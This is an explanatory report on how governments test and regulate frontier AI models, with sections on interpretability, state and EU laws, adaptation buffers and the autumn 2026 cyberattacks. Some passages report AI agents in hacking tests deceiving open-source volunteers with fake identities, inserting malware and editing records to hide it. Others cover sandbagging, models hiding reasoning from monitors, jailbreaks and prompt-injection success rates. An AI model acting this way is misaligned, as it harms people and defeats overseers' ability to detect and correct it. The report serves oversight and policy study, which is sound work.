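A government that cannot get a treaty can still study the AI systems its own companies build and hold those companies responsible for the results. The argument for focusing on these measures assumes that powerful AI will exist and spread whatever anyone does. If so, the useful questions are what each model can do, who has to disclose it, and who pays when a model causes harm.

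CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes one form of regulation that treats a new model like a spacecraft sent to explore. The developer would register the model before or during training and report any new abilities. Some discoveries would trigger an outside audit. The main purpose is to learn what models can do, because regulators cannot write sensible rules about abilities that have not been measured.

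Testing and regulation let development go ahead by default and rely on people noticing problems in time to correct them. This works for harms that start small, such as bad medical advice to a model's first few thousand users. It works much less well for a sudden catastrophe, since a fine or lawsuit afterwards would not undo the damage. It also doesn't replace containment entirely, because a regulator who blocks a release after a bad test result is still limiting who has access to a capability, and relies on the test to detect the danger.

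### How a government tests a model

AISI, the British government's testing institute, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its methods and its results up to October 2025. A test goes roughly like this:

1. Access. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind let the institute use a new model, often before release. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public version, so that they can see what the model is capable of.
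2. Tasks. The easiest to mark are questions with answers that a computer can check. Longer tasks include writing instructions for a laboratory experiment or attacking a simulated network. Specialists also try to get past the model's safeguards. The institute usually repeats each task ten times, because a model's answers vary.
3. Comparison. A score means little until someone knows how people do on the same task. People with doctorates scored 38 per cent on AISI's biology questions, and by 2025 the best models were doing up to 60 per cent better than that, which is a score of about 61 per cent.
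4. Report. The developer receives the findings. AISI publishes some results, mostly as trends across many models, and keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret.
5. Consequence. AISI cannot approve or ban a model. The developer decides what to repair and whether to release.

Some tests measure how much a model helps a person. AISI asked people with no scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the internet. If 20 in 100 people with only the internet had succeeded, for example, about 54 in 100 with a model would have. Carrying out the instructions is much harder than writing them, because it also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

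The arrangement depends on goodwill, but it seems to do some good. AISI found that tricking one model into giving certain kinds of dangerous answers took 40 times as much expert effort as tricking another released six months earlier. Developers had their own reasons to improve, so the gain cannot all be credited to AISI. AISI also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and also depends on cooperation from developers. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but their methods differ. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences. A shared method would make results easier to compare, although two institutes with different tests are less likely to overlook the same danger.

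Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people during its hacking tests. Researchers had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the volunteers who ran the project and used several fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When somebody else noticed the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

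AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its work at the end of September, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning the tests. The institute cannot completely avoid a trade-off, because a sealed test is safer for outsiders but reveals less about what the model would do in the world.

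### What the tests miss

A test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest task. AISI tracks the length of the longest hacking task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that by spring 2026 the institute's longest task, at 12 hours, had become too short. AISI could still calculate a limit when it capped how much text a model could process per attempt. Without that cap, which a well-funded attacker would not have to observe, models succeeded too often for the calculation to work.

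A model can also become more capable after passing a test if developers improve the software that turns it into an agent. In late 2024, the best such software from outside developers raised success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent without any change to the underlying models. That advantage had shrunk by the time of AISI's latest tests, but a test on release day still measures only what the model can do with the software available then.

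Models are also harder to test when they can recognise a test. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so testers have to keep rebuilding their tests. A model might deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but by October 2025 it had no evidence of a model doing it unprompted.

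Sudden jumps in ability are harder to prepare for. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. A government that had planned its defences around either estimate would have had them ready too late. According to CSET, standard tests can find known kinds of danger in a model, but nobody yet knows how to search systematically for new ones.

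Testing a model at release is also late, since the company may already have used it internally for months. For this reason, Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that rules focused on release fail to address some of the most serious future risks. They also warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with the dangers they happen to hear about and miss those a developer doesn't disclose.

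One remedy is to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether the company would notice. They can study unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable.

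Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that the evaluators have less access than employees, although Sam Altman had promised them the same. Apollo's team also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. They may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The pilot is short and OpenAI can decline to renew it, so it is weaker than a legal right of entry, but it covers training and internal use, which a test at release would miss.

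### Reading a model from the inside

All these tests measure what a model does and writes. Interpretability researchers instead study the activity inside the model. If their methods were reliable, an inspector could check whether a model that behaved well in a test was also planning to behave badly later.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly tried to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

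The change is partly a response to models that reveal less of their reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and their written reasoning may not explain why.

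One of the team's tools, the Jacobian lens, roughly translates activity in the middle of a model into words. A Jacobian describes mathematically how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. Researchers calculate how small changes at a middle layer would affect the model's later output, average the results over many pieces of text, and use that average to translate the activity. If a model solves a problem in two steps but writes only the final answer, the lens may show the result of the first step.

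Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens. They sort the model's internal activity into groups, calculate a separate dictionary for each group and largely discard the bad ones, because some pieces of text add mostly noise to the average. The new lens finds intermediate steps more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

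Anthropic already runs monitors based on this kind of translation, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from complete explanations a year earlier.

Others still hope to understand models much more fully. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In October 2026, now at the company Goodfire, he used modern AI tools to examine 500 of them at random and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this could guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together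 with others. No one knows yet whether the method will work on the millions of neurons in a frontier model.

For now, interpretability tools are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a tool shows that a model is concealing something, a regulator has good reason to investigate the model or delay its release. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the tool may have missed the problem.

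### The rules in force or coming

No American federal law imposes general safety duties on frontier developers, so states have written their own laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could start fining their developers in August 2026.

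| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of general-purpose models sold or offered in the EU; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they disclose | A public safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A public safety framework | Technical documents and a public summary of training data; the largest models also need risk assessments |
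| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | No, though the code calls for outside evaluation in many cases |

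Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law resembles the other state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require them. New York has already opened registration for the companies its law covers, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

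For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation would be about $1 million, or ten minutes' revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The American laws therefore depend more on publicity, lawsuits and employees. California protects staff who report serious dangers, which matters because an outsider would rarely know that a published framework was misleading.

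California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the developers assess the risk themselves, and the law gives the state no power to stop that use.

A threshold based on training operations can miss capable models. Jared Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If his figure includes every stage of training, California's law probably does not treat those models as frontier models. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company could use the gap to disclose less. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it will catch more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier.

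Companies also have considerable control over what the public learns. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points to this problem in OpenAI's proposal for a national law, which builds on state laws. A developer would write its own framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to withhold as trade secrets. An annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether its report was complete. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator and that an independent party settle disputes over what they withhold.

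Defining a reportable incident is also difficult. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. "Dangerous model behaviour" may be harder to define than a cyberattack. The definition would have to exclude trivial incidents, which would overwhelm regulators, without allowing companies to withhold warning signs.

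### Voluntary review in Washington

The voluntary review under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 has these steps:

1. A developer offers a new model for evaluation.
2. Officials test its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
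4. The developer and officials together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order allows the government up to 30 days of access but gives it no veto. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the change as a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation.

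The secrecy makes the system hard to judge. Publishing the hacking benchmark might help attackers, which is a reason to keep it classified. But the order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the wider testing framework in August without publishing it.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that an administration could use its influence over early access to punish companies it dislikes. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. The June restrictions on Fable and Mythos showed that the government can still suddenly use other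 powers under a voluntary system.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a broader accord that covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. Both *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describe it as voluntary. *AISN #83* names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

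The accord does more than the June order to address models in training, and OpenAI presents its agreements with the four evaluators as fulfilling it. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to a large extent, how its models are tested.

### Mandatory tests and licences

OpenAI proposed a stricter system in June. Its federal blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, undergo annual audits, and report incidents. The federal law would override state laws about the same risks.

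The deadline is the weakest part, because CAISI would be most likely to miss it when several powerful models arrived at once. Suppose CAISI could finish one evaluation a month, and five developers each released a model every two months. Every two months, CAISI would evaluate two of the five models, and the other three would be released without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests giving an overworked evaluator a limited extension instead. A draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year, but much of the difficulty is hiring experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

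Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the tests and auditors that the federal system needs would take years to develop. In the meantime, companies might face neither set of rules. The simplest solution would be to keep each state rule in force until its federal replacement worked.

Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, is modeled on aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse a release. Amodei's November proposals go further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. A government agency or licensed outsider would then test the model, and regulators could stop training, internal use or commercial release if the danger was unacceptable.

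In the spring, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested the strictest version, a system like the one for new medicines. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so officials could stop a release without having to find a danger themselves.

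This would give regulators real power, but drug approval is hard to copy. A drug trial tests one medicine on patients with a specific disease, and researchers agree beforehand on what counts as success. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and experts have no accepted measure of how likely it is to escape control. If developers had to prove that a model was safe in every use, regulators could approve nothing. Regulators would have to settle for evidence about a few severe dangers, which would bring the proposal closer to Amodei's.

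Slow reviews would also be a problem, because open-weight models recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the license review for an American model took a year, people would download a foreign equivalent in the meantime. Short reviews with the power to block a release seem more workable than reviews as extensive as drug trials, if the government has the staff to complete them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that some government review will probably be necessary, but warn that arbitrary standards could turn it into a test of a company's relations with officials.

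### What the rules cannot reach

Open-weight models create the largest gap. Rules about incidents depend on developers being able to watch their models in use, which is impossible once people run them on their own machines. Safeguards are also easy to lose. The safety organisation SaferAI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark, The Next Web reports. Closed models fail too, and another organisation found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but developers of closed models can repair a flaw for every user at once.

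A regulator can still act before an open model is published. Testers could remove the model's safeguards, as some users will, and judge it by how it then performs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop such tests now, so that a frightened government has options other than a ban. They admit that the standard for approving an open model might be prohibitively high. Europe's stricter duties already apply to the largest open models as well as closed ones.

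A foreign company that does no business in a country could ignore that country's rules, and people there could still download its model. Governments have more influence over businesses that don't hide their use of open models. Tests also help those businesses, such as a hospital choosing a model. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, hid malicious instructions in material that models had to process. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed them in 2.3 per cent of cases within 15 attacks, while one of Nvidia's open models did so in 94.3 per cent. Such results would not matter to a criminal, so countries need better defences against the dangers from open models that testing cannot prevent.

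Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they regulate. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for those companies or used to. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with developers, and Khan observes that whoever defines a measure of danger largely decides what the law means. Auditors paid by the company they examine have a similar conflict of interest.

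Regulators have well-known ways to reduce this influence. They can publish their methods, invite outsiders to check them, keep the final decision for themselves and keep former company staff out of cases involving their old employers. Khan also questions whether private auditors are necessary when there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to examine directly. Direct government examination would remove the financial conflict, but it would give more influence to an administration that favours particular companies.

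Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill shows why the suspicion persists. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, said the draft had some good provisions but would have overridden significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz, who reports the dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that the bill was clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have replaced. Amodei answered Calvin by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it, so legislators need their own experts to read such drafts.

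Large companies can afford tests and audits more easily than small ones, and might welcome rules that keep competitors out. The state laws address this by reserving most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Testing is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so a company that can afford the training can probably afford the tests. Delay is a more serious burden than the cost, particularly for a new company with one product and little cash. But a revenue limit exempts small companies from most duties even if they build a dangerous model. A fairer rule would base the duty to test on what a model can do, and have the government pay for the first test.

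Under the California law or OpenAI's blueprint, a company could disclose an alarming result and release the model anyway. Disclosure makes this riskier for the company, since customers may leave and a court could later treat the ignored warning as evidence of negligence. A company can also change its plans because of what it learns from testing, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although no regulator had ordered it to.

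That is reasonable protection against ordinary harms, for which courts can order compensation. It fails for harms too large for any company to pay for, such as an epidemic. For those few dangers, a regulator needs the power to block a model's release, and sometimes its training or internal use. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

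## Preparing society for AI that has already spread

A regulator that can block releases has no power over a model that people have already downloaded. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a columnist at Semafor called it futile to enforce a ban on such models and said it would be better to prepare for a world where anyone can run powerful AI without safeguards. Preparation focuses on protecting what an attacker might target. Fixing software flaws and stockpiling face masks, for example, help protect people whichever model the attacker uses.

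### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes to treat the lag between frontier models and freely available ones, currently a matter of months, as an "adaptation buffer". During this time defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can get ready for it. The buffer runs from the date when defenders get a clear warning of a dangerous ability to the date when that ability becomes widely available. Toner would lengthen it at both ends:

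- Limited delay postpones wide availability. Toner values the present practice of keeping the most capable models closed while open equivalents follow months or years later, and supports narrow measures to extend that gap.
- Better forecasts bring the warning forward. AI companies have begun to run "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a biological weapon. A good trial could show that an ability is close before any model fully has it.

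Forecasting is less controversial because it restricts nobody. But forecasts can be badly wrong, as AISI's estimates of hacking ability were in the spring of 2026. Even a correct forecast helps only if defenders believe it enough to spend money.

Toner suggests, among other things, using the time to train critical infrastructure operators, build the hacking skills of new frontier models into defensive software before criminals have them, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Toner is not a security specialist and offers these ideas as a rough sketch.

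Whether a buffer is long enough depends on who has to use it. Suppose it lasts six months. A cloud provider that can test and install repairs on all its machines in two months has four months to spare. A hospital may need 18 months, which would leave it exposed for a year after the buffer ends. Only the manufacturer can change the software in the hospital's scanners, the hospital cannot close wards for updates, and the money has to come from next year's budget.

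| Illustrative case | Buffer | Cloud provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | Ready 4 months early | Ready 12 months late |
| Three months' extra delay | 9 months | Ready 7 months early | Ready 9 months late |
| Three months' earlier warning as well | 12 months | Ready 10 months early | Ready 6 months late |
| Hospital also cuts its own time to 10 months | 12 months | Ready 10 months early | Ready 2 months early |

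Doubling the buffer gives the cloud provider time it does not need and still leaves the hospital exposed. The hospital catches up only when it also becomes faster, for example by paying a specialist company to maintain its systems. Criminals can look for the least prepared organisation, so average readiness is a poor measure of how safe a country is.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a method for finding useful defences. They divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops an AI ability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Preventing development and limiting who has an ability are ways to act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three:

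- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence makes the use less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. If the target is a power grid, avoidance could include international agreements to track down and prosecute the attackers, and better ways to detect intruders before they act. As a defence, the grid company could use AI to find and repair its weaknesses, and exchange warnings with other companies. Remedies would come from many organisations. Hospitals would need backup generators, engineers would practise restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme would spread the losses.

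Modest measures at each stage can combine to give strong protection. Suppose that 100 groups would attack if nothing stood in their way. The threat of prosecution deters 20 of them, defences stop 90 per cent of the other 80, and backups halve the damage from the eight attacks that succeed. Total damage is then 4 per cent of what it would have been without these measures. If a new AI model makes the defences only 50 per cent effective, the figure rises to 20 per cent, but with the defences alone it would be 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the measures fail independently. An attacker who disabled the backup generators along with the grid would defeat both the defences and the backups.

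Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure whether they work. They call the capacity to do this resilience. The process can be very slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but an adaptation buffer for AI may last only half a year.

### Resilience or a single point of control

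Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for resilience in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are answering the writer Derek Thompson, who argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its own makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan identify three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of expected harm and not harm that anyone has demonstrated.
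- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers or executive orders.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the better its justification should be. The American order that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 had all three. It responded to a feared misuse, its burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the Commerce Department imposed it by letter, without any new law. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release much less extraordinary, and regard chip export controls as modest.

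Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single point of control. If someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, that control fails everywhere at once, and a country that has relied on it has no other defence. Trying to prevent this would require ever wider restrictions, first on open-weight models and then perhaps on access to closed ones. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop. Resilience consists of many separate defences, so a mistake at one power company need not weaken defences elsewhere.

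Their main historical evidence is the early internet. Self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and testing software automatically. Governments did not restrict computers. For years, free tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and they have mostly helped defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely than an intruder can.

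This history gives more reason for optimism about finding flaws than about repairing them, and repair was what held back volunteer software projects during Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the earlier change was painful and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk now. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) argues that national policy should give small utilities, schools and local governments tested defensive tools and instructions for using them, because these organizations can't develop their own.

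Governments have underinvested in resilience despite its usefulness, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the difficulty of ordinary policymaking. A legislature has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to get warnings to thousands of organisations. In the United States, many bodies can block or delay each step. Restricting a few AI companies, by contrast, takes only one decision by the president, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the businesses that created the risk.

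Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is a strong reason to invest in resilience but a weaker reason to oppose restrictions, since they themselves say that holding back a model may help in the short run. Their first mark, demonstrated harm, is also a poor guide to the worst dangers. Waiting for it is sensible when the harm is a stolen database, but an engineered epidemic could kill a great many people before the harm was fully demonstrated.

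### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a significant rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's own security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other AI systems. Some victims lost services, and others found intruders in their systems.

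The attackers exploited weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than new kinds of flaw. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC warned that AI tools can now find in minutes weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years, and said that basic security matters more than ever.

The increase was especially sharp in Japan. The Nippon.com article *Double Trouble* reports that companies notified the privacy regulator of 830 breaches in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day from April to June. The total since April reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counts breaches whether or not the attacker used it, so the figures do not show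 how many AI caused. Several companies may also report the same attack if it hit a supplier they share.

The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to automate much of a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that some intruders gained privileged access in less than three hours. A hosting site had removed the original program on 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition remained available.

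On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from ARTEX to automated attacks in general. It said these attacks had targeted governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, but named no victims. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the American cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies and on infrastructure operators.

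The FBI's advice reflects the speed of the attacks. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants computers to take the first defensive steps automatically, such as isolating a machine or cancelling a stolen password, and staff to review them afterwards. But it wants a person to approve each payment. The difference makes sense because staff can reconnect a machine isolated by mistake but may never recover money sent to a thief.

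Both attackers and defenders were short of skilled people. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes security firms overwhelmed with requests for help, and a gang that asked a company trying to meet its demands to wait until the gang had "capacity".

### The PHP emergency

The programming language PHP runs around 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October its maintainers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws researchers had found with the help of AI. Details had leaked two days early, and attackers were searching for vulnerable sites within hours of the release. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* recounts that the NCSC told organisations that could not install the fixes to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services, parts of Wikipedia and the Australian government website carrying advice on the emergency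 all went offline.

Three weeks later, security specialists knew of millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Many sites had not installed the fixes, so the low number of break-ins is not good evidence that the defences worked. The flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit on a live website than in a laboratory, and some break-ins may still be undetected.

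The speed of repairs closely matched the contrast between the cloud provider and the hospital. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites that had not shown a repaired version of PHP on 22 October:

| Who installs the updates | Repaired after two days | Repaired after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 96% | 96% |
| The owner of each cloud server | 13% | 23% |

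The true figure for owners may be somewhat higher, since some systems install patches without changing the version number that outsiders can see. But the gap is too large for this to explain much of it. American officials confirmed that attackers were using one of the flaws five days after the patch came out. By then, hosting companies had patched most of the sites they maintained, while most other sites were still vulnerable. More time would have helped the owners only a little, since over half of those who installed the patch within two weeks did so in the first two days.

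A large company can also patch software that its customers could not patch themselves. In *php2shell*, the French hosting company OVHcloud describes how its engineers wrote patches for eight old versions of PHP that the maintainers no longer support, and installed them across 5,000 servers without customers having to do anything.

However, moving everyone to a few large suppliers creates the single point of failure that Kapoor and Narayanan want to avoid. In October a ransomware attack on IDC Frontier, a Japanese cloud provider, disabled services for 495 companies and local governments. One, a frozen food distributor, had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. A competent supplier is probably still the safer choice for most small organisations, but they need a way to keep working when it fails.

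Hurried repairs can also cause harm, because every repair changes a system that was working. More than 17,000 new software flaws were published each month in October and November, about four times the 2025 average. The US Director of National Intelligence said, according to IPinfo, that patching kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network.

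Neglect caused much of the PHP emergency. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years without realising how serious it was. The organisation responsible for PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and 73 per cent of installations ran unsupported versions. Paying for a few more maintainers would have cost far less than the emergency.

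Britain is now spending more on cyber defence. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* lists £60 million for the first phase of an automated national defence system and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* puts the annual cost of cyberattacks to British organisations at almost $20 billion, and the two sums together are roughly 1 per cent of that. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that organisations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap".

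The NCSC's annual review came to a similar conclusion. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* quotes it as saying that AI "did not create" existing weaknesses but "revealed them". This is encouraging because organisations already know how to fix weak passwords and outdated software. But they had already had years to do so, which is a problem for Toner's approach because a longer buffer will not protect an organisation that acts only when an attack begins.

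### Why defences against disease take longer

Defences against a biological weapon need a much longer buffer than software repairs, because they depend on physical goods, people and, often, agreement between countries.

Vaccines show the problem most clearly. Researchers have to identify the germ, design a vaccine and test it on people, then factories have to make it and clinics have to give it. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials reached patients in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast and built on years of earlier research, but it still took nearly twice as long as the six-month buffer in the hospital example. Defenders also cannot make a vaccine specific to a germ that nobody has built yet. Toner therefore favours drugs and vaccines that work against many germs, and factories that can switch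 quickly to a new product.

DNA synthesis screening is also slow to introduce, in this case because it has to cover nearly every supplier in every country. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which can check each order for dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. Nouri suggests using AI to compare every order with a regularly updated database. One company might install such software in weeks, but a buyer refused by nine suppliers can go to a tenth, and getting nearly all of them to screen orders takes laws and negotiations.

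Masks, gloves and other protective equipment need no scientific breakthrough, but factories can't expand overnight, and every country tries to buy at once when an outbreak begins. Governments have to stock up beforehand, store the equipment near the people who will need it and replace it as it ages. Unlike a software patch, the same equipment helps against many diseases, so governments have little reason to wait for a precise forecast before buying it.

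### A biology trial that models have overtaken

The need for these defences depends partly on how much AI helps people without training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

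This is better evidence than a written test, because the novices had to handle the materials themselves. The result is consistent with AISI's finding that models help untrained people write laboratory instructions, if practical skill was the main obstacle in 2025. That would support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that governments should concentrate on the steps that follow getting the information, such as obtaining materials and equipment.

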